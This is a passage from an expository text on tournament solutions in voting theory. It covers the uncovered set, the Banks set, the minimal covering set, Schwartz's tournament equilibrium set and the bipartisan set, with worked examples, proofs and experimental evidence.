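| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| All | 103 | 65 | 78 |

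Of the decisions, 63 percent fell inside the uncovered set, or 76 percent counting near misses. The 2008 paper's summary that outcomes "overwhelmingly lie in or near the uncovered set" is fair only if near misses are counted, since fewer than half of the large committees' decisions fell inside the set.

The perfect score in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because the uncovered set there took up about 64 percent of the *Pareto set*, the region of policies for which there is no alternative that everyone prefers. Decisions scattered evenly over that region would have landed in the uncovered set about 18 times out of 28. The second row is stronger evidence because its uncovered set took up only 18 percent of the Pareto set. An even scatter would have put about 5 decisions inside, and the committees put 17 there. The Pareto set contained 101 of the 103 decisions, but it is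 much larger than the uncovered set.

The same researchers later tested the uncovered set against the *strong point*, the policy beaten by the fewest others, which makes it similar to a top Copeland scorer. They divided the plane into four slices around the strong point and found that slices containing more of the uncovered set received more decisions, a result significant at the 1 percent level. If committees were drawn only toward the strong point, each slice should have received about a quarter of the decisions.

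Sauermann (2021) raises a more serious challenge in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, arguing that the committees were looking for fair outcomes. The uncovered set usually lies in the middle of the ideal points, where payments also tend to be most equal, so the earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations. Sauermann also doubts that participants reason strategically enough to find the set, since researchers took more than two decades to write a program that could find it.

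To separate the explanations, Sauermann had five-member committees choose points on a plane, and varied which points gave members equal payments while keeping the uncovered set fixed. Sauermann reports that 94 percent of decisions fell inside the uncovered set when it contained the equal-payment points, compared with 4 percent when it did not.

This is strong evidence against the strategic explanation of the earlier results. It is weaker evidence against the uncovered set itself, because both research teams calculated the set from each participant's own payment. If participants also care about fairness, their preferences differ from those the payments imply, and their uncovered set may differ too. The experiment still shows that someone who knows only how each option affects each voter's own interests can badly misjudge which options majorities will support.

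## The Banks set

Miller showed that foresighted voting on amendments always leads to an uncovered option. He also conjectured that every uncovered option could win under some order of voting, but this turned out to be false. The *Banks set* contains exactly the options that can win under some order of foresighted voting, although it is defined using only wins and losses.

### Chains and their top members

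A *chain* is a set of options with no cycle among them, so its members can be ranked with each beating all those below it. A chain is *maximal* if adding any other option would create a cycle. The Banks set consists of the top members of all maximal chains.

In the running example, a, b and c form a chain, because a beats b and c, and b beats c. Adding d would create a cycle of a, b and d, and adding e would create a cycle of b, c and e. The chain is therefore maximal, and a is in the Banks set.

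An easier test is that an option is in the Banks set exactly when it tops some chain and no outside option beats every member of that chain. If an outside option beats every member of a chain, it can be added at the top without creating a cycle, so the chain is not maximal. Conversely, if no outside option beats every member, more options may still fit lower down, but none can go above the top member. Adding options until the chain is maximal therefore leaves the same member on top.

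| Top member | Chain | Why no outside option beats all of it |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c | d loses to b, and e loses to a |
| b | b, c, d | a loses to d, and e loses to c |
| c | c, d, e | a loses to d, and b loses to e |
| d | d, a, e | b and c both lose to a |

Option e beats only b, so it tops only two chains, e alone and e with b. Since a beats both e and b, e is not in the Banks set.

The same argument rules out every covered option. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x beats every member of any chain with y on top. The Banks set therefore lies inside the uncovered set and, like the uncovered set, never includes an option that every voter ranks below another.

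### What foresighted voters choose

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, asked how far someone who sets the order of votes can control the result. Under the *amendment procedure*, two options face each other, the winner faces a third, and so on until every option has come up. Banks assumed that voters know one another's preferences and vote for whichever option leads to the final result they like better. Suppose a committee chooses between a bill and an amended version, then votes between the winner and the status quo. If the status quo beats the original bill, voters know that the original bill would lose the last vote, so the first vote is in effect a choice between the amended bill and the status quo.

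Now let the five options of the running example come up in alphabetical order. The first vote is between a and b, and the winner faces c, then d, then e. If everyone simply voted for the option they preferred in each pairing, a would beat b and c, then lose to d, and d would beat e. Foresighted voters reason backward from the last vote:

1. The last vote is against e, which beats only b. Reaching this vote with a, c or d means getting that option, but reaching it with b means getting e.
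2. The vote before it is against d. Option a would lose to d, and c would beat d. With b, the real choice would be between e and d, and d would win. So a and b both lead to d, while c leads to c.
3. The second vote is between c and either a or b. Since both a and b lead to d, and a majority prefers c to d, c wins.
4. The first vote makes no difference, because a and b both lead to c.

The outcome is c, although voters 1 and 2 prefer a. Voter 1 ranks a first but votes against it if it reaches the second vote, because a would go on to lose to d, and voter 1 prefers c to d.

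Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a shortcut for this reasoning in 1984. It goes through the options from last to first and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far. The last option kept is the outcome. Here it keeps e, then d, which beats e, and then c, which beats both. Option b loses to e and a loses to d, so neither is kept, and the outcome is c.

Banks's theorem follows from the shortcut. The kept options form a chain, and no other option beats all of it, because every discarded option lost to one already kept. The outcome is therefore always in the Banks set. Conversely, suppose no outside option beats every member of some chain. If the chain's members come up after all the other options, in order from top to bottom, the shortcut keeps the whole chain and discards everything else, so the top member wins.

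Legislatures often require the status quo to be put to a vote last. Banks showed that the possible winners are then the top alternatives in maximal chains with the status quo at the bottom. In the running example, this requirement usually determines the winner.

| Option that comes up last | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| a | d |
| b | a |
| c | a |
| d | b |
| e | a, c or d |

The order of the other options matters only when e comes last, because the three options that beat e form a cycle. An option that comes last can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, since otherwise the outcome beats it. Without a Condorcet winner, every member of the Banks set therefore loses to another member, so the set has at least three members.

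### Seven options, one of them uncovered but unreachable

The Banks set and the uncovered set are the same in the running example. Brandt and colleagues give a case with seven options in which the two sets differ.

| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, f, g | c, e |
| b | c, d, e, g | a, f |
| c | a, d, e, f | b, g |
| d | e, f, g | a, b, c |
| e | a, f | b, c, d, g |
| f | b, g | a, c, d, e |
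| g | c, e | a, b, d, f |

Here c covers e, a covers f, and b covers g. Option d is uncovered, because it reaches a through e, b through f, and c through g. The uncovered set is therefore a, b, c and d.

A chain with d on top can contain only options that d beats, which are e, f and g. But e beats f, f beats g, and g beats e, so the chain can include at most two of them. There are three ways to choose two:

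- c beats all of d, e and f
- a beats all of d, f and g
- b beats all of d, g and e

Every shorter chain under d is part of one of these, so the options that beat all of the longer chain also beat all of the shorter one. No order of voting can therefore make d win. The other three uncovered options each top a maximal chain: a tops a, b, d, g; b tops b, c, d, e; and c tops c, a, d, f. The Banks set is therefore a, b and c.

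Brandt describes both sets in terms of maximal sets that have a Condorcet winner. The uncovered set consists of the winners of these maximal sets. One such set is d, e, f and g, where d beats the other three. The Banks set also requires that the alternatives below the winner contain no cycle, which excludes this example because e, f and g form one.

This makes membership depend on results that do not involve the option itself. If e beat g instead, then d, e, f and g would form a chain, and no other option would beat all four. Option d would then enter the Banks set, although its own wins and losses had not changed. Banks gives a nine-option example in which reversing one such result adds an option to the Banks set but leaves the uncovered set unchanged.

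Applying the uncovered set twice also removes d here, since d loses to the other three options that survive the first round. But this method does not always give the Banks set. In the running example, a second round removes c, which is in the Banks set because it wins when the options come up alphabetically.

### Finding one member and testing a given option

Finding some member of the Banks set is easy. Olivier Hudry showed in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (2004) that it takes time linear in the size of the tournament. The greedy method, which is the same as Shepsle and Weingast's shortcut, goes through the options once in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far. In the seven-option case, going alphabetically, the method keeps a, discards b, keeps c and discards the rest, so it finds c.

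The greedy pass cannot easily show that an option is not in the set, because another order might have ended with it. Seven options have 5,040 orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proved that deciding whether an option is in the set is NP-complete. If the option is in the set, the right chain proves it and can be checked quickly. But a method that decided membership quickly in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

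Woeginger's proof starts from the problem of coloring a network with three colors so that no two neighbors match. Brandt and colleagues present a later proof that starts from a logic puzzle, a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The proof turns the puzzle into a tournament with an option d to test and one option for each term in each clause. Option d beats all the terms, and the other results work as follows:

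- Each clause has a *blocker*, which beats d and all the terms except those in its own clause. A chain topped by d must therefore include a term from every clause, or some blocker would beat all of it.
- Between each clause and the next there is a *spacer*, which loses to the terms before it and beats the terms after it. Each spacer loses to d and has a blocker of its own, so the chain must include every spacer too.
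- Terms in earlier clauses beat terms in later ones, unless the two contradict each other, as p and "not p" do. In that case the later term wins. The two terms then form a cycle with any spacer between them, so the chain cannot include both.

A chain that puts d in the Banks set therefore contains at least one term from every clause and no two terms that contradict each other. Making those terms true solves the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives such a chain, so testing whether d is in the Banks set is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

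Producing every tournament takes more and more voters as the number of options grows, so this proof alone does not show that the problem is hard for a small committee. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, proved that it is hard even with five voters. They rewrote the puzzle so that all the clauses containing p come before those containing "not p", and likewise for every other letter. Two voters agree only that each term and spacer beats its own blocker. Another two agree only on the reversed results between contradictory terms. The remaining results contain no cycle, so a fifth voter can rank the options in line with all of them.

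For short menus the difficulty hardly matters. Ten options have only 1,023 nonempty subsets, and a computer can check each one almost instantly.

### Is being reachable a reason to choose an option?

For a group that already uses the amendment procedure, the Banks set describes what foresighted members might decide. It is less clear that the group should regard all those outcomes as good choices. In the running example, c can win only if e comes up last, so c is on the shortlist because a chair who wanted c could order the votes to get it. Its place there reflects the chair's power and doesn't show whether c is a good choice.

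The case for the Banks set is stronger if several reasonable procedures lead to it. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, describe a committee whose members remember past decisions but do not look ahead. The committee adopts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier one. If theproposals are e, d, c, b and a, in that order, the committee adopts e, then d, then c. It then rejects b, which loses to e, and a, which loses to d. This procedure is the same as the shortcut for foresighted voting, except that the options come up in the opposite order.

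Here the committee stops at c because it refuses to adopt anything worse than a decision it has already improved on, not because of a chair's tactics. But Thomas Schwartz objected that it should also compare new proposals with those it considered and immediately rejected. According to Miller and colleagues, such a process leads to the top cycle instead. They reply that earlier decisions may deserve special attention, for example if the committee temporarily put them into effect. That is plausible for a committee that acts on its provisional decisions, but not for one that compares a list of options in a single meeting. Miller and colleagues also leave open why members would vote as the process requires.

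The Banks set also appears when voters choose which options to propose. Miller and colleagues reached this result by assuming that people propose an option whenever doing so would get them a better outcome if nobody proposed anything further. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) object in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* that this is shortsighted, because others may add proposals later. They let proposers anticipate those additions and still find that the possible outcomes are exactly the Banks set.

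Real voters do not always look so far ahead. Dutta and colleagues discuss a 1950s bill to give federal money to local schools in the United States. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment denying the money to segregated schools. In their simplified account, a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, no funding to the amended bill, and the original to no funding. Foresighted voters would have rejected the amendment to save the original bill, but the result was no funding. One explanation is that representatives would have struggled to justify to their constituents a vote against the amendment. The example counts against the assumption of foresight more than against the Banks set, which contains all three options in a three-way cycle.

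Reachability also depends on the voting procedure. Brandt and colleagues note that many legislatures in the civil-law tradition vote yes or no on one option at a time and stop when one passes. Under that procedure, foresighted voters can reach anything in the top cycle, even an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose the voters have the earlier rankings abcd, dabc and bcda, and the options come up in the order c, d, a, b. If the group got as far as a, it would accept a, because rejecting it would lead to b, and a beats b. If it got as far as d, it would accept d, because rejecting it would lead to a, and d beats a. It therefore accepts c at the first vote, because rejecting it would lead to d, and c beats d. If being reachable were enough to justify an option, it would justify c here, even though all three voters prefer b.

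Restricting the argument to the amendment procedure avoids this result, but then that procedure needs a defense. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that actual agendas, notably in the US Congress, often take other forms, which give the agenda setter more power even over strategic voters. Showing that some sequence of majority votes produces the Banks set is not enough, because other sequences produce the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, according to a 2013 theorem by Sean Horan that Brandt and colleagues report.

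The ban on cycles inside a chain is hard to defend unless a procedure gives a reason for it. In the seven-option case, d beats e, f and g, and it is unclear why a cycle among those three should count against d. The rule can also favor options with fewer wins over options with more. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, constructed a tournament of 36 options in which the Banks set consists of the 27 options with 17 wins each and excludes the nine with 19.

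The Banks set is monotonic, since extra wins for the top member of a chain cannot help any outsider beat every member of that chain. But like the uncovered set, it violates stability, since deleting the rejected option e from the running example removes c from the chosen set.

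## The minimal covering set and other sets built on stability

In the running example, c belongs to the uncovered set and the Banks set only because it beats e, which is in neither set. In 1988 Bhaskar Dutta proposed a rule that ignores such wins. It tests a possible shortlist against one outside option at a time, so that option's wins over other outside options don't count.

A set of options is a *covering set* if, for every option y outside it, some member x beats both y and every member of the set that y beats. This means that x covers y when all other options outside the set are removed. The *minimal covering set* is the smallest covering set.

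In the running example it consists of a, b and d, which form a cycle: a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. There are two outsiders to test:

- Option c beats only d among the three. Since b beats both c and d, b covers c.
- Option e beats only b. Since a beats both e and b, a covers e.

No smaller set passes. The only member of a one-member set would have to be a Condorcet winner, and there is none. Suppose instead that the set has two members, x and y, and that x beats y. Because x is not a Condorcet winner, some outsider z beats x. Then x cannot cover z, and y could cover z only if y also beat x, which it does not.

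Brandt traces the reasoning to the stable sets of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. On their view, an objection to an option matters only if it comes from an option that is itself acceptable. Under Dutta's test, a win likewise counts only if it is over an acceptable option, so beating e does not help c.

In the seven-option case, the test also gives a better reason for excluding d, which was hard to defend under the Banks set. The Banks set excludes d because the three options d beats form a cycle. The minimal covering set is also a, b and c, but it excludes d because d loses to all three.

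### Dutta's theorem

Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one smallest covering set, and that every other covering set contains it. The rule therefore always gives a single shortlist.

The hardest part is showing that two covering sets always have a member in common. Dutta proved this by induction on the number of options, but a later result about lotteries gives a shorter proof. Every tournament has exactly one maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in expectation. The options with positive probability in this lottery form the bipartisan set.

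If a lottery is maximal for the members of a covering set, it is also maximal for the whole menu. No member beats the lottery in expectation, and no outsider does either, because the member that covers the outsider does at least as well against every member. Since the whole menu has only one maximal lottery, every covering set contains the bipartisan set, so no two covering sets are disjoint.

Brandt completes the argument by showing that if no tournament has two disjoint covering sets, then the options shared by any two covering sets also form a covering set. The options shared by all covering sets therefore form the smallest covering set.

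### Six options that all survive the earlier tests

Applying the uncovered set twice to the running example also leaves a, b and d, so a different example is needed to show whether Dutta's rule can give a different result. A tournament with six options, numbered 1 to 6, is enough. In it, i beats i + 1, i + 2 and i + 4, counting modulo 7 and ignoring 0.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | A chain that puts it in the Banks set |
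|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| 5 | 2, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 6, 1, 3 |

For each chain in the last column, no option outside the chain beats every member of it. All six options are therefore in the Banks set, and so all six are uncovered. Repeating either rule eliminates none of them.

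The minimal covering set contains only 1, 2 and 4. These form a cycle, and each outsider fails the test:

- Option 3 beats only 4 among them, and 2 beats both 3 and 4.
- Option 5 beats only 2, and 1 beats both 5 and 2.
- Option 6 beats only 1, and 4 beats both 6 and 1.

In the full tournament, 2 fails to cover 3 only because 3 beats 5, 1 fails to cover 5 only because 5 beats 6, and 4 fails to cover 6 only because 6 beats 3. The three outsiders, 3, 5 and 6, form a cycle of their own, which keeps them all in the uncovered set. Because each is uncovered as long as the other two remain, they cannot be rejected one at a time, but Dutta's rule rejects all three together.

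The options 3, 5 and 6 also form a cycle, but they are not a covering set, because nothing covers 1 when it joins them. Option 1 beats 3 and 5 and loses only to 6, and 6 does not cover 1 because 5 beats 6.

Doubling every number modulo 7 turns 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 4 into 1, and turns 3 into 6, 6 into 5 and 5 into 3, without changing which option beats which. A tournament solution must therefore choose 1, 2 and 4, or 3, 5 and 6, or all six. Options 1, 2 and 4 have three wins each and the others have two, so Dutta's choice of 1, 2 and 4 is the natural one if any options are to be excluded.

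### What the rule keeps and what it gives up

The minimal covering set is monotonic and composition-consistent. Unlike the uncovered set and the Banks set, it is also stable.

If X is the minimal covering set of two different menus, it is also a covering set of the combined menu, because each alternative outside X is tested separately. No smaller set inside X could be a covering set of the combined menu, because it would also be a covering set of each separate menu.

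Deleting rejected options is also harmless. X is still a covering set after the deletion. Suppose some smaller set Y inside X were now a covering set too. Then each member of X outside Y would be covered by a member of Y. Each deleted option is covered by a member of X, so, because covering is transitive, Y would also have been a covering set on the original menu, which contradicts the minimality of X.

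The price is Moulin's condition γ, which the rule violates by rejecting c in the running example.

Dutta also characterized his rule, and Brandt later generalized the result. The minimal covering set is the finest rule that satisfies two conditions. The first is that deleting rejected options never changes the choice. The second is that the rule may reject a single option and keep all the rest only if another option covers the rejected one.

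Suppose a rule of this kind chooses the set X, and we delete all but one of the rejected options. The rule must still choose X, so it rejects only that one option, and some member of X must cover it. This holds for every rejected option, so X is a covering set and contains the minimal covering set.

A group that wants a shorter list without giving up the first condition must therefore sometimes reject a single option that nothing covers. Suppose five options stand in a circle and each beats the next two. A sixth option, f, beats two that are not next to each other on the circle and loses to the other three. An option that covered f would have to beat both of the options f beats, but the two that each circle option beats are next to each other. Nothing covers f, so the minimal covering set keeps all six. The bipartisan set leaves f out, because f loses more often than it wins against an option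 drawn at random, with equal chances, from the other five.

### Computing it

Testing every subset of the menu would take exponential time. Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer found a much faster method in 2008, which Brandt and colleagues present in their handbook chapter:

1. Start with the bipartisan set, which linear programming finds quickly.
2. Add each outsider to the current set on its own, and list those that no member covers.
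3. If the list is empty, stop.
4. Otherwise find the bipartisan set of the listed options alone, add it to the current set, and return to step 2.

Step 1 is safe because every covering set contains the bipartisan set. Step 4 adds only part of the list because some listed options may not belong in the answer. Brandt and Fischer proved that if the current set lies inside the minimal covering set of the menu, so does the minimal covering set of the listed options. The bipartisan set of those options is safe to add because it lies inside their minimal covering set.

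In the running example and the numbered case, the method stops at once, since the bipartisan sets are already a, b, d and 1, 2, 4. In the circle example, it starts with the five options on the circle and adds f, because none of them covers it. Each round adds at least one option, so there are never more rounds than options.

The same fact about listed options also gives a method that does not use the bipartisan set, but its worst-case running time is exponential.

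### A general recipe

Brandt observed that covering is only one possible test for outsiders. For any tournament solution S, he looks for the smallest set such that, when any single outsider is added to it, S does not select that outsider.

| Rule used as the test | When an outsider stays out | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|
| Reject only an option that loses to all others | Every member beats it | Top cycle |
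| Uncovered set | Some member covers it | Minimal covering set |
| Banks set | For every chain it tops, some member beats the whole chain | Minimal extending set |

The last row shows the *minimal extending set*, which Brandt introduced. It equals the minimal covering set in the running example and the numbered case. Brandt gives a ten-option tournament in which the minimal covering set contains every option and the minimal extending set leaves out one.

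The recipe does not work with every test. When the test is the Copeland set, some tournaments have several smallest sets, and some have no set that both keeps all its own members and rejects every outsider. But Brandt and colleagues proved in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that the recipe can produce every stable rule from a test that never rejects more than one option at a time.

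A tournament can have more than one minimal extending set. Brandt had conjectured that there is always only one, which would have made the rule monotonic and stable and placed it inside both the Banks set and the minimal covering set. Work on an older rule led to the conjecture's refutation.

### Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz introduced the *tournament equilibrium set* in 1990 while studying how voters who can cooperate eventually agree on one option. He argued that some losses matter more than others. A majority that wants to replace an option y must still choose among the options that beat y, and some of those may be weak.

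In *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) call an option a *serious challenger* of y if Schwartz's rule chooses it from the smaller tournament of options that beat y. A set is *retentive* if it contains all the serious challengers of its members. The tournament equilibrium set is the smallest retentive set, meaning one that contains no other retentive set, or the union of all such sets if there are several.

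The definition is recursive but not circular. The options that beat y never include y, so each step applies the definition to a smaller tournament, until the answer is obvious. The steps are short in the running example.

| Option | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d |

Where the middle column lists two options, the one that beats the other is the only serious challenger. The three options that beat e form a cycle, so all three are serious challengers. A retentive set that contains a must also contain its serious challenger, d, and d's serious challenger, b. The serious challenger to b is a, which is already in the set. Any retentive set that contains c or e must also contain a. The smallest retentive set is therefore a, b and d, which is also the minimal covering set.

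Schwartz conjectured that no tournament has two separate smallest retentive sets. Without assuming this, he proved that his rule always chooses from the Banks set, and others showed that it is composition-consistent. But Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton, and later Nicolas Houy, proved that the rule is monotonic if and only if the conjecture is true, and stable under the same condition.

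For more than two decades the evidence favored Schwartz's conjecture. A computer check of every tournament with up to twelve options, and of many larger random ones, found no exception. In 2013 Brandt, Maria Chudnovsky, Paul Seymour and five other mathematicians proved that exceptions exist. They did so by refuting Brandt's conjecture about the minimal extending set, which would have followed from Schwartz's. Their proof used the probabilistic method, which shows that a randomly built object has some chance of having a given property, so at least one object with that property must exist. The proof shows that an exception with about 10<sup>136</sup> options exists, but does not construct it.

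*A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) soon gave an explicit counterexample with 24 options to Schwartz's conjecture. The later paper on stable rules explains how to build it. A computer search found a tournament of thirteen options in which Schwartz's rule chooses every option except one, z, and still does so if every result involving z is reversed.

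The larger tournament consists of two copies of those twelve, X and Y, without z. Each option in Y has the same results against X as z had against the original twelve, either before or after the reversal, and the same holds for each option in X against Y. The rule therefore chooses exactly X when any one option from Y is added to X. The twelve menus formed this way together contain all 24 options, so stability requires the rule to choose X from the 24. By the same argument, stability requires it to choose Y. The rule cannot do both, because X and Y have no option in common.

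The construction works for any rule. A stable rule that rejects an option must therefore choose it once all of its results are reversed.

The 24-option tournament is not a counterexample to Brandt's conjecture. Nobody has found a concrete tournament in which the minimal extending set violates monotonicity or stability.

### Does so rare a failure matter?

Brandt and Seedig wrote that the first counterexample was too large to have any practical consequences for Schwartz's rule. This is hard to dispute, since it has more options than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). However, a later counterexample has only 24 options, which is a realistic number.

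Several results limit the risk. Yongjie Yang's *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016) proved the conjecture for every tournament with up to fourteen options, so the smallest exception has between 15 and 24 options. In November 2026, Dickey and Terzoglou, who used AI for most of the research, proved that a tournament of any size has only one smallest retentive set if at least one option loses to four others or fewer. This condition is easy to check, and every tournament with ten options meets it because its options lose 4.5 times on average. It is unknown whether five losses would also be enough.

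Brandt, Brill and colleagues, in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*, concluded from the failed searches that the rule has its good properties in practice. For a committee with a dozen options this is true, because the proofs cover every case. For longer lists, the evidence comes partly from random tournaments, and real ones are not random. Still, 24 options have 276 pairwise results, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrange them into one of the rare bad patterns by nominating options.

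A better reason to hesitate over Schwartz's rule, the tournament equilibrium set, is that the minimal covering set is easy to compute and has the same properties in every tournament. Deciding whether an option belongs to the tournament equilibrium set was already known to be NP-hard, and Dickey and Terzoglou proved that it is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A chain is a short proof that an option belongs to the Banks set, but no such quickly checkable proof exists in general for the tournament equilibrium set unless NP equals PSPACE, which most researchers believe is false.

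The difficulty remains even if every subset of the menu has only one smallest retentive set, so it does not come from rival retentive sets. In the hard cases that Dickey and Terzoglou constructed, finding some member takes only quadratic time, but testing a particular option is still hard. Whether one can always find a member quickly is an open question.

As a compromise, Brandt, Brill and colleagues replace Schwartz's self-reference with the top cycle, so the serious challengers of y are the top cycle of the options that beat y. They proved that the smallest retentive set is then always unique, and that the resulting rule is monotonic, stable and quick to compute. In the running example, the rule also returns a, b and d.

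But this rule is not composition-consistent. Suppose the five options of the running example, as a group, form a three-way cycle with two further options. The rule then returns all seven options, including c and e, although it would exclude c and e if the original five were the only options.

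## The bipartisan set and its lottery

The minimal covering set excludes an option only if some chosen option covers it. The bipartisan set can also exclude an option that nothing covers, because that option does worse on average than a mixture of others. The bipartisan set is defined using a game between two parties.

### Two parties naming options

In the game that Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton introduced in 1993, two parties each name an option without knowing the other's choice. The party whose option beats the other's scores 1, and its opponent scores −1. If both name the same option, both score 0. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, credits the name "bipartisan set" to the game theorist Roger Myerson.

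If there is a Condorcet winner, a party that names it can never lose. Without one, every option loses to some other option, so an opponent who can predict a party's choice can always beat it. The party can protect itself with a *mixed strategy*, drawing its option from a lottery. The parties' strategies are in *equilibrium* if neither party could raise its expected score by changing only its own strategy. The bipartisan set consists of the options that have positive probability in equilibrium.

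In the running example, both parties draw from a, b and d with probability 1/3 each. The table gives the score of every option against each of these three.

| Option named | Against a | Against b | Against d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| d | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |

No option has a positive average against this lottery, so no strategy can do better than break even. The bipartisan set is therefore a, b and d, the same as the minimal covering set.

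The probabilities have to be equal. Against a lottery over a, b and d, option a gains when b comes up and loses when d does, so it breaks even only if b and d are equally likely. The same calculation for b shows that a and d are equally likely. For larger tournaments, let g(x, y) be 1 if x beats y, −1 if y beats x, and 0 if they are the same option. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option y,

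Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) g(x, y) ≥ 0.

### Why there is exactly one such lottery

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. By the theorem, there is a number v such that the first party can secure an expected score of at least v, and the second party can prevent it from getting more. Both parties have the same options and the same scoring, so whatever one can secure, the other can too. Since their scores add up to zero, v must be 0.

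Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton also proved that there is only one such lottery, and Brandt and Grundbacher credit David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan (1995) with an independent proof. One proof uses only the distinction between odd and even numbers.

Suppose p and q were two different maximal lotteries. Neither can lose to the other on average, so p's expected score against q is 0. That score is an average over the options p uses, and none of them has a positive score against q, so each must score 0. By the same reasoning, every option that either lottery uses scores 0 against both.

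Subtracting q's probabilities from p's gives differences that add up to 0, and every option in use scores 0 against them. These conditions are linear equations with whole-number coefficients, so if they have a solution other than all zeros, they also have such a solution in whole numbers. We can halve all of these whole numbers repeatedly until at least one is odd.

Each option's equation adds or subtracts the numbers of all the other options and gives 0. Adding a number has the same effect as subtracting it on whether the result is odd or even, so the other options' numbers have an even sum. All the numbers together add up to 0, which is also even, so the option's own number is even. This applies to every option, which contradicts one of the numbers being odd. The two lotteries must therefore be the same.

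A similar argument shows that the bipartisan set always has an odd number of members. If we write their probabilities as fractions with the lowest common denominator, the numerators and the denominator are all odd.

### An uncovered option that loses on average

The circle of five options from the discussion of Dutta's theorem shows that the bipartisan set can be smaller than the minimal covering set. Options 0 to 4 form the circle, and each beats the next two, so 3 beats 4 and 0, and 4 beats 0 and 1. The sixth option, x, beats only 0 and 2. No option covers x, so the minimal covering set contains all six options.

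The maximal lottery gives each option on the circle a probability of 1/5. Each of these options beats two others on the circle and loses to two, so its expected score against the lottery is 0. Option x beats 0 and 2 but loses to 1, 3 and 4, so its expected score is −1/5. It gets no probability, and the bipartisan set is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Someone who favors x could object that this depends on treating the five options as equally likely. Option x always beats an opponent who names only 0 or 2, and no other option or lottery does. Within the game, the reply is that such an opponent would be easy to exploit. But a committee choosing among six proposals is not playing this game, so it is fair to ask why the game's equilibrium should count against x. A better defense of the bipartisan set would derive it from properties that a committee has reason to want.

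### Monotonicity, stability and reversed results

One can test whether an option y belongs to the bipartisan set by removing y and finding the maximal lottery for the remaining options. Option y belongs to the set exactly when its expected score against this lottery is positive.

If y's score against the lottery is not positive, the lottery remains maximal when we add y back to the menu. There is only one maximal lottery, so y gets no probability. Conversely, if y gets no probability on the full menu, the lottery remains maximal when we remove y, so y's score against it cannot be positive.

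Monotonicity follows because additional wins cannot lower y's score against the lottery for the other options, which does not depend on y's results.

The set is also stable. If the rule chooses the same set X from two menus, both menus have the same maximal lottery, because X has only one. No option on either menu has a positive score against this lottery, so it is also maximal for the combined menu. It remains maximal if options with zero probability are removed.

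Reversing all of y's results changes the sign of its score in this test. The score is never 0, because its numerator is found by adding and subtracting an odd number of odd numbers, and so is odd itself. An option is therefore in the bipartisan set either before or after the reversal, but not both. In the running example, e scores −1/3 against the lottery over a, b and d. If e instead beat a, c and d and lost to b, it would score 1/3 and join the set.

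### No stable rule is more selective

Brandt and colleagues used such reversals to prove that no stable tournament solution is more selective than the bipartisan set. They measure selectivity by the average number of options a rule chooses across all tournaments of a given size, counting every tournament equally.

The proof starts from the result behind the 24-option counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture: if a stable rule rejects an option, it must choose that option once all of the option's results are reversed. Each tournament on n labeled options can be paired with the one in which every result of option y is reversed. A stable rule must choose y in at least one tournament of each pair, and so in at least half of all tournaments. The same holds for every option, so the rule chooses at least n/2 options on average.

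The bipartisan set contains y in exactly one tournament of each pair, so its average size is exactly n/2. With three options, for example, there are eight tournaments. Six have a Condorcet winner, which is the only option chosen, and two are cycles, in which all three are chosen. The average size is therefore 12/8, or 1.5.

Because the theorem is about averages, another stable rule may exclude a member of the bipartisan set in a particular tournament. Brandt and colleagues give an example of such a rule that is also monotonic. But any rule that always chooses from within the bipartisan set, and sometimes chooses fewer options, is not stable.

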